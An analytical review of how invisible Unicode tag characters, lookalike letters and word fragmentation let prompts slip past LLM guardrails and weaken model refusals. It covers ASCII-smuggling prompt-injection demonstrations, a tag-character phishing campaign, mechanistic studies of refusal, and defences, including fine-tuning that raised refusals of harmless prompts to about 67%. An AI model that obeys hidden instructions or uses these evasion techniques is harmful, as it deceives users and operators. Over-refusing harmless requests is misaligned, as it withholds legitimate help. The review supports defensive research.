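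Other companies have taken a similar position. In December 2025 the security company LayerX tested the reverse trick, in which a custom font shows the user a dangerous command while the page's underlying text stays harmless. All eleven assistants tested called the page safe. Paz reports in *Poisoned Typeface* that every vendor except Microsoft considered the problem outside the scope of model security and pointed to social engineering. Microsoft fixed it. Google first gave the report a high priority, then downgraded and closed it, according to Xakep's *Рендеринг шрифтов заставляет ИИ-помощников одобрять вредоносные команды* (2026). The trick changes the font and not the characters, so it isn't a character variant, but the argument over who is responsible is the same.

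As of October 2026, Google is not known to have publicly reversed its position on tag characters. The emoji result from January suggests that Gemini was still accepting hidden text about four months after FireTail's report, but it doesn't show whether Google has since changed how Gemini handles tag characters.

### Use against real people

Public sources don't always separate tests from attacks. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes FireTail's finding as an "AI Incident" involving direct harm (*Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned*, 2025), but the events behind that entry are researchers' tests. Anyone who counts incidents from such a list will count tests as cases of harm. Here, "demonstration" means that researchers attacked their own accounts or test pages, "attempted attack" means that someone targeted real people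 or working systems, and "confirmed harm" means that someone has documented a resulting loss.

The clearest attempted attack with character variants was aimed at email filters. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports that a Microsoft team had written a rule to detect tag characters as part of its research on prompt injection, and that on 9 February 2026 the rule began flagging more than 1.3 million messages a day. The earlier level was several thousand or about 21,000, depending on the press account. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, fell almost to zero at weekends and dropped sharply after 15 May, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、1日230万件のフィッシングメールを検出 「見えないUnicode文字」でフィルター回避* (2026).

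The researchers found no instructions to an AI assistant in a sample of the messages. The senders had put a tag character inside financial words such as "funding" to hide them from filters. About 96% of the flagged volume followed one pattern, offering business loans and credit from hundreds of disposable, finance-themed domains, ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports.

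This works the same way as guardrail evasion, except that the recipient is a person instead of a large model. The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* quotes Microsoft's belief that the senders cared less about simple keyword filters than about the machine-learning classifiers that now sort much of the world's email. Those classifiers are closely related to the guardrails that Hackett and colleagues tested.

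The trick doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft's other defences, such as sender reputation and image analysis, caught more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. If that share held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages depended on the special rule. The 99% figure is Microsoft's own, and other mail services may have done worse. ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing platform that relayed the messages, told ITPro that its moderation gives the same result with or without the invisible characters. The campaign targeted real users, but neither company has published a count of people who lost money, so harm is possible but unconfirmed.

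Most known attempts to manipulate deployed assistants use ordinary characters. Microsoft found 31 companies that had hidden instructions in the web addresses behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, so that a click would tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* collects other examples, including hidden requests for good reviews in academic preprints and a July 2026 court filing with a message to AI models in three-point white type. The court sanctioned the plaintiff. The article also cites a study that found hidden prompts in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés.

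TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes FireTail's method as white text in font size zero, which is easy to confuse with invisible characters but needs a different remedy. White text consists of normal letters, so a filter for tag characters won't remove it, but a guardrail trained on ordinary language might recognise it.

| Case | Invisible characters? | Target | Grade |
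|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace the Red, 2024 | Yes | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration, since fixed |
| FireTail, September 2025 | Yes | Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | Demonstration |
| FireTail, January 2026 | Yes | Gemini, Grok | Demonstration |
| Miggo, January 2026 | No | Gemini | Demonstration |
| Loan phishing, February 2026 onwards | Yes | Email filters | Attempted attack |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, February 2026 | No | Assistants' memory | Attempted manipulation |
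| Court filing, July 2026 | No | Any model that processes the filing | Attempted manipulation |

There is no known confirmed case of a character variant making a deployed assistant harm a real user. Attempts with ordinary text suggest one reason, which is that white text and web addresses already reach the model without special characters that an operator might filter out.

The absence of a case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim of an invisible instruction sees a wrong summary and may blame the assistant, and a reviewer who reads the logs on an ordinary screen sees nothing unusual. Microsoft's search is more informative because its rule matched the characters themselves, over several months and a very large volume of mail. The messages Microsoft sampled contained no smuggled instructions. A sample can still miss something rare, though, and about 4% of the flagged volume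 didn't fit the loan pattern, which would be some 95,000 messages on the busiest day.

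## Why can a model understand text that its filter misses?

Three differences between a guardrail and the model behind it can explain why the model understands an altered prompt that the guardrail misses. Their tokenisers may split the text differently, the guardrail may be smaller and trained on fewer examples of altered text, or the two may receive different versions of the prompt. These causes often act together but need different remedies. An operator can test for each by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

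| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different splits | Put another tokeniser in front of the same classifier | The classifier catches the altered prompt |
| Smaller size or less practice | Keep the tokeniser and use a larger classifier, or one trained on altered text | The new classifier catches it |
| Different inputs | Give the guardrail the exact copy that the model received | The guardrail catches it |

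Different inputs are the easiest cause to check, because the operator only needs to log what the filter and the model each received. The inputs can differ even when a prompt contains no unusual characters. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guardrails on harmful requests written plainly but sent through a channel that text-only guardrails don't read. A text-only guardrail lost nearly all its detections, while one that could read that channel blocked 99 of 100. A more accurate text classifier would not have helped, because the requests never reached it. Normalising only the filter's copy of a prompt, or only the model's, risks the same kind of mismatch.

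### Lookalike letters in a harmless task

The effect of unusual tokens is easiest to see in a harmless task such as detecting AI-written text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector built on RoBERTa, a small language model that many classifiers use as a base. They replaced a growing share of the characters in AI-written English texts with lookalikes and counted how many texts the detector no longer flagged.

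| Characters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts that got through | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Creanga and Dinu suggest that the lookalikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, which the detector's learned statistics don't cover. In RoBERTa, these tokens must be rare rather than unknown, because its tokeniser starts from bytes and can represent any character.

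A simplified classifier shows why rare tokens matter. Suppose it adds up one learned weight per token and flags any text that scores above 2. If "low" has a weight of 3.0 and "er" has 0.2, "lower" scores 3.2 and is flagged. With a Cyrillic о, the word becomes l|о|w|er. If the three single letters have weights of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the total is 0.4 and the word gets through. The weight for "low" has no effect because that token is no longer in the input. Training adjusts a token's weight mainly when the token appears in the training text, so the weight of a very rare token means little. A real classifier combines tokens in more complicated ways but has the same problem.

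Evasion stops rising at about 41%, and Creanga and Dinu don't explain why. The average number of replacements kept growing, so they had not run out of letters to replace. Some words were also still intact, because if replacements fall at random, the share of five-letter words with at least one rises from 67% at the 20% rate to 83% at the 30% rate.

A better clue is that the mean score at every rate is close to the share of texts that the detector still caught (0.590 and 59% at the 20% rate, for example). That would happen if almost every text scored near 1 or near 0, with some scores switching from one end to the other and the rest hardly changing. The texts whose scores hardly change may contain evidence that lookalikes leave intact, such as punctuation. Or the detector may tend to label text "machine-written" when it recognises little of it. That would fit its poor calibration, since at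 its default threshold it also labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written. The height of the plateau is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 30% evasion at the default threshold without stating how many letters were replaced.

NFKC normalisation did not change the evasion rate, as expected, because it leaves Cyrillic letters as they are. Mapping the lookalikes back to Latin letters before tokenisation cut evasion from 41% to 2%. The detector stayed the same, so the unusual characters caused nearly all the misses. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data. Tokens from altered words are rare in the classifier's training both because the tokeniser seldom produces them from ordinary text and because the training text contained few altered words.

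### Tokeniser or model family?

The best-known evidence that the tokeniser matters comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. In *TokenBreak*, its researchers Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) took texts that nine classifiers had caught and made one kind of small spelling change to them. The table gives the share that then got through.

| Classifier's task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
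|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 11.90% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.28% | 78.93% | 0% |
| Toxic language | 25.26% | 76.05% | 0% |

A plausible reason is how each tokenizer splits text. Unigram compares complete splits, so a familiar word inside an altered one is more likely to stay a single token than under BPE or WordPiece.

But the tokeniser and the model family varied together. All three BPE classifiers were RoBERTa models, the WordPiece ones were BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones were DeBERTa-v2 or XLM-RoBERTa. These families also differ in architecture and training text, either of which could affect the result. The spam row comes closest to a fair comparison because it compares RoBERTa with XLM-RoBERTa, its multilingual relative, and the difference there is only about 4 percentage points.

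Schulz and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. They split the text with a Unigram tokeniser, translated the pieces into the vocabulary of each BPE or WordPiece classifier, and left the classifiers unchanged. The average evasion rate fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. Almost all of the drop came from the WordPiece classifiers, whose average fell from about 56% to 18%, while the BPE average fell from about 11% to 8%. So the tokeniser explains a large part of the WordPiece failures, but something else must contribute to the remaining failures.

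The zeros for Unigram also support only a narrow conclusion. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection caught only 35.6% of the samples even before they were respelled. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that Chester's altered prompts for Prompt Guard 2 targeted Unigram tokenisers, although those prompts were often too garbled for the LLM to understand fully. Unigram's advantage may also disappear with random typos, which don't target any tokeniser. *RETVec* (2023) found that typos hurt text classifiers with BPE and with SentencePiece, a package that uses Unigram by default, about equally.

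*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by comparing fourteen language models that shared an architecture, training data and starting values but used different tokenisers. On simple English questions with typos, spacing errors and lookalikes, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy. Losses varied much more with styled Unicode letters. The average was 53%, but the model with the tokeniser from XGLM, a multilingual model, lost only 11% because that tokeniser applies NFKC before splitting the text. For styled letters, normalisation before the split therefore mattered far more than the splitting method. The models were answering questions, not acting as guardrails, and the test can't rank BPE, WordPiece and Unigram because the ready-made tokenisers differ in several ways at once.

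### Size, practice and the final verdict

Altıntaş and colleagues found little evidence that guardrails miss altered text because they are small. They trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way, and the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered text. Training on unusual splits seems to help more than size does. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models further training on many different splits of English text, and the models became more robust to unusual splits in other languages as well.

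Guardrails of nearly equal size can also respond very differently to the same text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts in full-width letters to Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. The tokeniser or the training could explain the difference, but size can't.

As Zhang and colleagues report, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) start from a proof that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from benign ones. They then built prompts that the model can decode but a filter with limited computing power can't, and defeated four production systems and fourteen downloadable guardrails. Lookalike letters are much easier to decode. A lookup table undid almost all of them in the RoBERTa experiment, so this theoretical limit doesn't justify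 a guardrail missing them.

A guardrail may recover the meaning of a harmful prompt and still label it safe. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on guardrail activations to distinguish harmful from harmless plain prompts, then applied it unchanged to altered prompts. When the text had invisible characters between the letters, the probe detected harmful content but the guardrail returned "safe" for about 8 in 100 harmful prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 7 in 100 with WildGuard. Looser versions of the test gave much larger numbers, partly because the probe recognised individual prompts from its training. Even the stricter version doesn't show that the guardrail could have used the information for its verdict, only that the information was present.

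The right repair depends on whether the text's content is present in the guardrail's activations. If it is, training the guardrail to give better verdicts may be enough. Otherwise, the operator has to convert the text into a form the guardrail can read or use a different guardrail that can read it.

### How models recover the word

LLMs can often understand a word that the tokeniser has broken up. To study how, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models harmless quiz questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the activations with the model's vector for every vocabulary entry. They counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, the models had recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens.

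Recovered words could be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To check, Yang and colleagues removed them from the activations at the positions of their letters:

h' = h − (h · w)w

Here h is the activation and w is the direction associated with the original word, so the formula subtracts the part of h that points towards that word. Accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues began the subtraction in the early layers, but hardly changed when they began it late. The models therefore seem to depend on the rebuilt word early in their processing. The team also blocked the letters of each word from exchanging information through attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions. Blocking it in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy.

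A model can recover the original tokens and still answer incorrectly. Splitting the text into characters lowered accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by 31 to 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B, even though Llama recovered more of the original tokens than Qwen did. Much of Llama's recovery happened in later layers, which may have been too late to help.

Broader tests also show that models still understand text when its split into tokens changes, though to very different degrees. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only how the text of 20 benchmarks was split.

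| Model | Usual performance kept, random split | Usual performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Zheng and colleagues trace this robustness to instruction training, the stage at which a model learns to answer requests. Before this training, models also understood much of the meaning, but they treated the odd splits as misspellings and imitated them until their output became nonsense.

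Some scores fall close to chance, which the averages don't show. On one set of easy science questions with four answer choices, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85.4% to 36.4% correct when the text was split into single characters, and guessing would give about 25%. English is also a favourable case. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found that Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 24% with random splits and 41% with single characters, Qwen3-8B lost 11% and 16%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 10% and 21%.

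In a harder test, the model has to name the broken word. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave five models 20 fragmented safety-related words each. Qwen-2.5-7B identified 60% of them, Llama-3.1-8B 45%, Mistral-7B 40%, Qwen-3-4B 35% and Gemma-3-4B 30%. With only 20 words per model, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78% for the best result and 15% to 52% for the worst, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The researchers didn't measure how often a guess would succeed.

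Li and colleagues treat these results as evidence of substantial comprehension, which is fair, but the models also failed on 40% to 70% of the words. A model may do better on a full prompt, which gives more context than an isolated word. But it may still fail to understand the one word that names the subject of the request, and then it can't give a useful answer even if it tries to comply.

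## Why does splitting words weaken a model's own refusal?

A model that recovers a broken word may still fail to refuse the request that contains it. Li, Wu and Liu, who tested how often models could name fragmented words, argue that character changes make the tokeniser split the words that mark a request as dangerous. In their account, the model often recovers enough of the meaning to answer, but the pieces trigger refusal less strongly than the whole words do. The team attributes this to safety training, which seems to contain no deliberately broken words.

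They tested the chain on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others.

| Claim | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting safety-related words weakens refusal | Change either those words or neutral ones, and compare | Causal, though the change may also hide the word's meaning |
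| The later layers lose the refusal signal | Copy activations between the plain and altered prompts | Causal for the copied activations, but imprecise about the layer |
| Weaker refusal at the first word leads to harmful answers | Compare first-word scores with whole answers | Correlational |
| Safety training lacks broken words, and this is why refusal fails | Search public training data | Correlational |

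### The logit gap

To choose the next token, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Li and colleagues take a set R of words that open refusals and a set C of words that open compliant answers. The logit gap at the first word of the answer is

G = max(z_r for r in R) − max(z_c for c in C)

where z is a word's score. A positive gap favours refusal. Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the best refusal word is e^G times as likely as the best compliance word. In an invented example, "Sorry" scores 14 and "Sure" scores 5, so the gap is 9 and "Sorry" is about 8,100 times as likely. If an altered prompt brings the scores to 10 and 11, the gap becomes −1 and "Sure" is 2.7 times as likely.

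Computing the gap takes little work because the model doesn't have to write an answer, but the gap is useful only if it predicts whether the model will refuse. Li and colleagues checked this on 100 prompts for each of four models. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The ROC-AUC was 0.98 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen-3, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.66 for Qwen-2.5.

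Qwen-2.5 answered only 21 of its 100 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval around its 0.66 runs from just above 0.5 to about 0.8, and the gap may predict almost nothing for that model. Llama's figure is based on only 12 answered prompts. Pooling the four models gives 0.84, but some of that may come from differences between models. If a model with small gaps also refuses less, the pooled figure rises even if the gap predicts little within each model.

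Zero is also a poor dividing line between refusing and answering. Mistral's gap favoured refusal on all 50 plain harmful prompts in one of the study's tests, but in the validation test Mistral answered 48 of 100. A model can start with a refusal word and still comply. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found a simple case in Qwen2.5-3B, where an intervention restored the "I'm" of "I'm sorry" but the model continued with "happy".

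### From a flipped gap to a harmful answer

Li and colleagues searched for altered versions of prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They report that the gap flipped from favouring refusal to favouring compliance on 80% to 100% of refused prompts, depending on the model. The baselines in the paper's defence experiments are lower for some models, at 65% for Llama and 69% for Qwen-2.5.

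These rates come from a deliberate search, not ordinary spacing mistakes. On Qwen-3-4B, randomly inserted spaces flipped the gap on 29% of prompts within 20 attempts, compared with 86% for the search.

A language model then judged the answers to 167 prompts whose gap had flipped. Qwen-2.5 isn't in this count.

| Model | Flipped prompts | Harmful answer | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
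| Mistral-7B | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 41 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| All four | 167 | 30 (18%) | 50 (30%) | 87 (52%) |

The paper's abstract reports that 48% of the flips produced "genuinely harmful outputs". That figure includes both harmful and partly harmful answers, which the judge's instructions define as answers with significant caveats in the partly harmful case. Fully harmful answers made up 18% of the flips, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 24%. More than half of the flips led to a refusal, an evasion, general information or an answer to a different question.

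Mistral's row probably overstates the effect of the altered characters. The researchers searched at most 50 prompts per model and flipped 46 of Mistral's, but Mistral refuses only about half of these prompts in plain form. The researchers therefore seem to have counted a prompt as refused if its gap was positive, regardless of Mistral's actual response. Some of its 30 harmful or partly harmful answers may be to requests that it would have answered anyway. Without Mistral, the fully harmful share is 15%, and the share that is fully or partly harmful is 41%.

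The labels are also uncertain because the judge model received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it couldn't account for refusals or specific details that came later. In a separate check on 180 of Llama's answers, pairs of judge models gave the same label 79% of the time on average, and the rate of harmful and partly harmful answers for a single setting varied by as much as 18 percentage points between judges.

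The search also flipped the gap on harmless prompts. XSTest is a public test set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. When a model's gap wrongly favoured refusing such a question, the search flipped the gap in 64% to 100% of cases, similar to the rates for harmful prompts. Splitting words therefore seems to weaken refusal in general, including mistaken refusals.

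### Does the split itself matter?

Splitting words into different tokens can weaken refusal even when the letters stay the same. A character variant changes both the letters and the tokens, but Geh and colleagues changed only the tokens. On AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2. Scores also rose for all three models on two other sets.

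This effect has a limit. When the team sampled random tokenisations of a single harmful request, Llama 3's score rose and then fell as the splits moved further from the usual one. They suggest that the model was gradually losing the meaning. A split has to disturb refusal more than understanding to produce a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues tested which words must be split to weaken refusal by altering either safety-related or neutral words in 200 HarmBench prompts. They also added a sixth model, Qwen-2.5-72B, to see whether a larger model would resist better. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of up to 200 altered versions got an answer without a standard refusal phrase.

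| Model | Safety-related words changed | Neutral words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |

The difference is between 16 and 28 percentage points for every model, well outside sampling error. It also appears with only one altered version per prompt, with rates of 5% to 18% for safety-related words and 1% to 11% for neutral ones. Because the researchers chose which words to alter, this is causal evidence that the choice of words matters. The largest model was the most resistant, but one large model isn't enough to show that resistance increases with size.

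In Gemma and Mistral, changing neutral words had most of the effect that changing safety-related words had. Something besides the loss of safety-related words must be weakening refusal in these models, perhaps the strangeness of the text or the number of attempts.

The test has a weakness that favours the fragmentation account. It counts an answer as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, and the paper includes answers that only ask whether the user made a typo. A safety-related word often names the subject of the request, so when it is split, the model may not refuse simply because it can't tell what the user wants. The experiment shows that splitting these words reduces refusals, but not that the model understood the request and complied.

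Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that refusal in two small models was not simply a reaction to keywords. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt in the test, with or without trigger words, and SmolLM2-1.7B refused 66% of those with trigger words and 59% of those without. The prompts without trigger words still stated their purpose in plain language. A model can refuse a prompt without an alarming word if the rest of the sentence conveys the meaning, so splitting such a word should matter most when no other words make the meaning clear.

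A different split isn't enough by itself either. Li and colleagues tried more than 520,000 single-letter changes to 194 prompts across four models. All of the changes altered the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point. The paper concludes that sensitivity is concentrated at a small fraction of positions, but its figures support this less clearly, because at 35% to 63% of positions at least one of the letters tried had an effect that large.

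### Unusual characters and broken words

Unicode changes often cause token splitting, but the two are different. Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of Unicode change on Qwen-3-4B. These moved the gap by 0.48 on average, while ordinary spaces moved it by 1.07, or 2.2 times as much. The researchers explain that the spaces split the safety-related words, while the Unicode characters added tokens next to those words and left them whole.

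That explanation works for a character beside a word, but less well for a lookalike or invisible character inside one, because a Cyrillic о in "lower" stops the merges that would have built "low". The average may combine kinds of character that split words with kinds that don't. It also leaves out the direction of each change, so a change that strengthened refusal counts as much as one that weakened it.

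The comparison uses one model and one tokeniser, and the ratio could differ for a tokeniser that applies NFKC or has more Cyrillic in its vocabulary. Both averages are small compared with the gaps of 9 to 16 that the study measured for plain prompts in three other models, so a typical single change of either kind would not stop a refusal.

An invisible character can hide a word from a guardrail but leave the model's refusal almost unchanged if the model's tokeniser keeps the word whole. A class of Unicode changes that often evades guardrails therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the model's refusal.

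Respelling gives some independent support for the fragmentation account. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) took 460 harmful requests in English, mixed in Hindi written in Latin letters, and then respelled important words by sound (for example, "dezain" for "design"). Without any added jailbreak wording, the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 10% in English to 24% with Hindi mixed in and 50% with respelling as well. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 6% to 34% and then 63%. Respelling lowered the rate for the other two models, from 65% to 55% for Gemma and from 74% to 68% for Mistral.

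Aswal and Jaiswal then estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal in Llama-3-8B. Whole safety-related words contributed strongly in the early and middle layers, but the pieces of respelled words contributed little. They chose prompts on which respelling had worked, so the analysis illustrates a mechanism but does not show how common it is. They also did not test respelled English alone. In one of their examples the supposed respelling is a Hindi translation, so the language may account for part of what they attribute to the tokeniser.

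### Where the model loses the refusal signal

What a model recognises as harmful can differ from what it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the markers that the chat format adds after it. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model refused at the second. Removing the added markers cut refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. Altering a prompt's characters leaves these markers unchanged, so any resulting loss of refusal must come from how the altered words affect processing in the model's layers.

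Li and colleagues looked for the layers responsible with activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and measure what changes. They ran the plain prompt and its fragmented version, and copied the plain prompt's activation into the fragmented run at the position where the answer begins, one layer at a time. The share of the gap that came back is

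restoration = (G_patched − G_fragmented) / (G_plain − G_fragmented)

If the plain gap is 9, the fragmented gap −1 and the patched gap 4, restoration is 5/10, or 50%.

Copying a whole activation avoids assumptions about how a model represents refusal. *Minionese* (2026) notes that researchers first found a single direction in activation space that controls refusal and later found families of such directions.

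The paper places the loss in roughly the last 30% of layers. The layers it lists as most important fit that range for Qwen-3 (28 to 35 of 36) and approximately for Gemma (24 to 30 of 34). But the list begins at layer 16 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and includes layers 15 and 16 of 28 for Qwen-2.5. These differences between models may have several causes, because patching used only 20 prompts per model, with margins of error of 15 to 21 percentage points, and each model has its own tokeniser.

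A smaller follow-up run in the same paper raises another problem. Restoration in Llama falls from about 105% in the first four layers to about 4% in layers 25 to 28. If the procedure was as described, restoration should approach 100% at the end, because the activation after the last layer alone determines the first word's scores. The falling numbers would make sense if the researchers had copied activations from the fragmented prompt into the plain one. In that case, most of the loss occurs between layers 13 and 20 in Llama and after layer 24 of 28 in Qwen-2.5.

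Aswal and Jaiswal's results also point to Llama's middle layers. A probe trained to recognise harmful English requests in Llama-3-8B worked on respelled ones up to about layer 17 of 32, after which its accuracy fell to chance. Retraining only the later layers cut the attack success rate on a separate set of respelled prompts from 46% to 22%. Changing the later layers can therefore repair some of the loss, but the retrained layers may be compensating for a fault that arises earlier.

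Patching also needs a control, because it may restore refusal merely by disrupting the jailbreak. Kwon studied a different jailbreak, which forces the model's answer to begin with "Sure, here is". Copying in an average activation from either harmful or harmless prompts restored refusal to 100%. Both activations apparently disrupted the forced continuation, regardless of the information they carried. Li and colleagues copied from the plain version of the same prompt, which is a closer match, and measured a gap instead of whole answers. Patching in a harmless prompt's activation would still help show whether the restored signal is specific to harm.

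The evidence is against a simpler general explanation, that the model pays less attention to a word once it is in pieces. In the later layers, attention from the start of the answer to the safety-related tokens fell by 29% in Qwen-3, 15% in Gemma and 11% in Qwen-2.5, but rose by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. The gap collapsed in all five models, and the amount of attention didn't predict the collapse in any of them. Llama and Mistral seem to attend to the pieces without getting the usual refusal signal from them.

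### What safety training has to do with it

Models get most of their tendency to refuse from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 50 plain HarmBench prompts, Li and colleagues measured average gaps before and after that training:

- Qwen-2.5-7B went from 1.6 to 13.6.
- Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.8 to 15.7.
- Mistral-7B went from 2.6 to 9.0.

This supports the idea that models learn a signal that fragmentation could disrupt. It doesn't show that safety training makes the signal depend on ordinary tokens, because the comparison used only plain prompts. A more direct test would fragment the prompts for the versions of each model with and without safety training, then compare how far the gap moves. If it moved as far in the versions without safety training, the cause would more likely be a general difficulty with fragmented text.

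Kwon's study shows why such a control matters. When he reduced the influence of the forced opening in Qwen2.5-1.5B by blocking attention to it early in the answer, the share of harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. The same step reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the version of the model without safety training, so the first drop is not by itself evidence that a safety mechanism recovered. He concluded that most of the opening's effect comes from the ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently.

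The main evidence that safety training is to blame for the weakness to fragmented prompts comes from a search of its data. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets (collections used to train models to be helpful and safe) and found no intentionally fragmented prompts. They searched for digits inside words, runs of very short fragments and odd capitals. When they tested the scanner on 270 texts they had fragmented themselves, it caught all of those with digits and 99% of those with odd capitals, but only 61% of those with inserted spaces.

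Most of the texts the scanner missed were lightly spaced. It caught 30% of the lightly spaced texts, 53% of the moderately spaced ones and all of the heavily spaced ones. It found no fragments in 30,000 examples, so we can be 95% confident that reliably detectable fragments occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000. For lightly spaced text, the limit is about 1 in 3,000. Li and colleagues reply that the alterations that flip the gap in their experiments are heavy enough for the scanner to catch.

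The scanner had no rule for lookalike letters or invisible characters, so the search provides little evidence about the Unicode variants that guardrails miss. The search also didn't cover the five models' own training data. The models' makers haven't published their full safety-training sets, and the researchers treat the public datasets as stand-ins. A company may have added altered prompts to its training set, particularly for jailbreaks that were already well known.

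Even a complete search could show only that the examples are missing. To show that their absence causes the failure, researchers have to add them and see whether the model starts refusing again. Li and colleagues added them through light retraining. Attacks then succeeded less often against three of the five models, but those models also began to refuse many harmless prompts, so the missing examples may be only part of the cause.

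## Which defences hold up on altered text, and what do they cost?

An operator can defend against altered prompts in five ways: clean the text, put a separate classifier in front of the model, run several copies of the prompt and take a vote, retrain the model, or have it reason before it answers. Li and colleagues, the Palo Alto Networks team, tried all five on the small open models in which they had studied refusal. They ran the comparison to test their account of refusal rather than to rank the defences, so some defences got more trials than others.

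The attack makes up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 HarmBench requests. The defence counts as failing on a request if any version gets a harmful or partly harmful answer. Under this standard, 87% of requests would count as failures even if each of 200 versions had only an independent 1% chance of working. The failure rates therefore can't be compared with those from studies that try each altered prompt once. The alterations are inserted spaces, digits in place of letters, scrambled letters, odd capitals, random noise and deletions. They don't include lookalike or invisible characters.

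The team measured over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest questions in ordinary spelling.

| Defence | Model | Attack success, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 on the input | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 8.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the input | Mistral-7B | 35.0% → 7.0% | 11.2% → 12.0% |
| Reminder in the system prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 11.0% | 7.2% → 25.6% |
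| Voting (SmoothLLM) | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% or 15.0% | 7.2% → 9.6% |
| Fine-tuning on altered prompts | Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 6.0% | 7.2% → 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on altered prompts | Mistral-7B | 35.0% → 30.5% | 11.2% → 30.4% |
| Preference training | Mistral-7B | 35.0% → 28.0% | 11.2% → 10.8% |
| Preference training | Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% → 18.0% | 6.0% → 5.6% |

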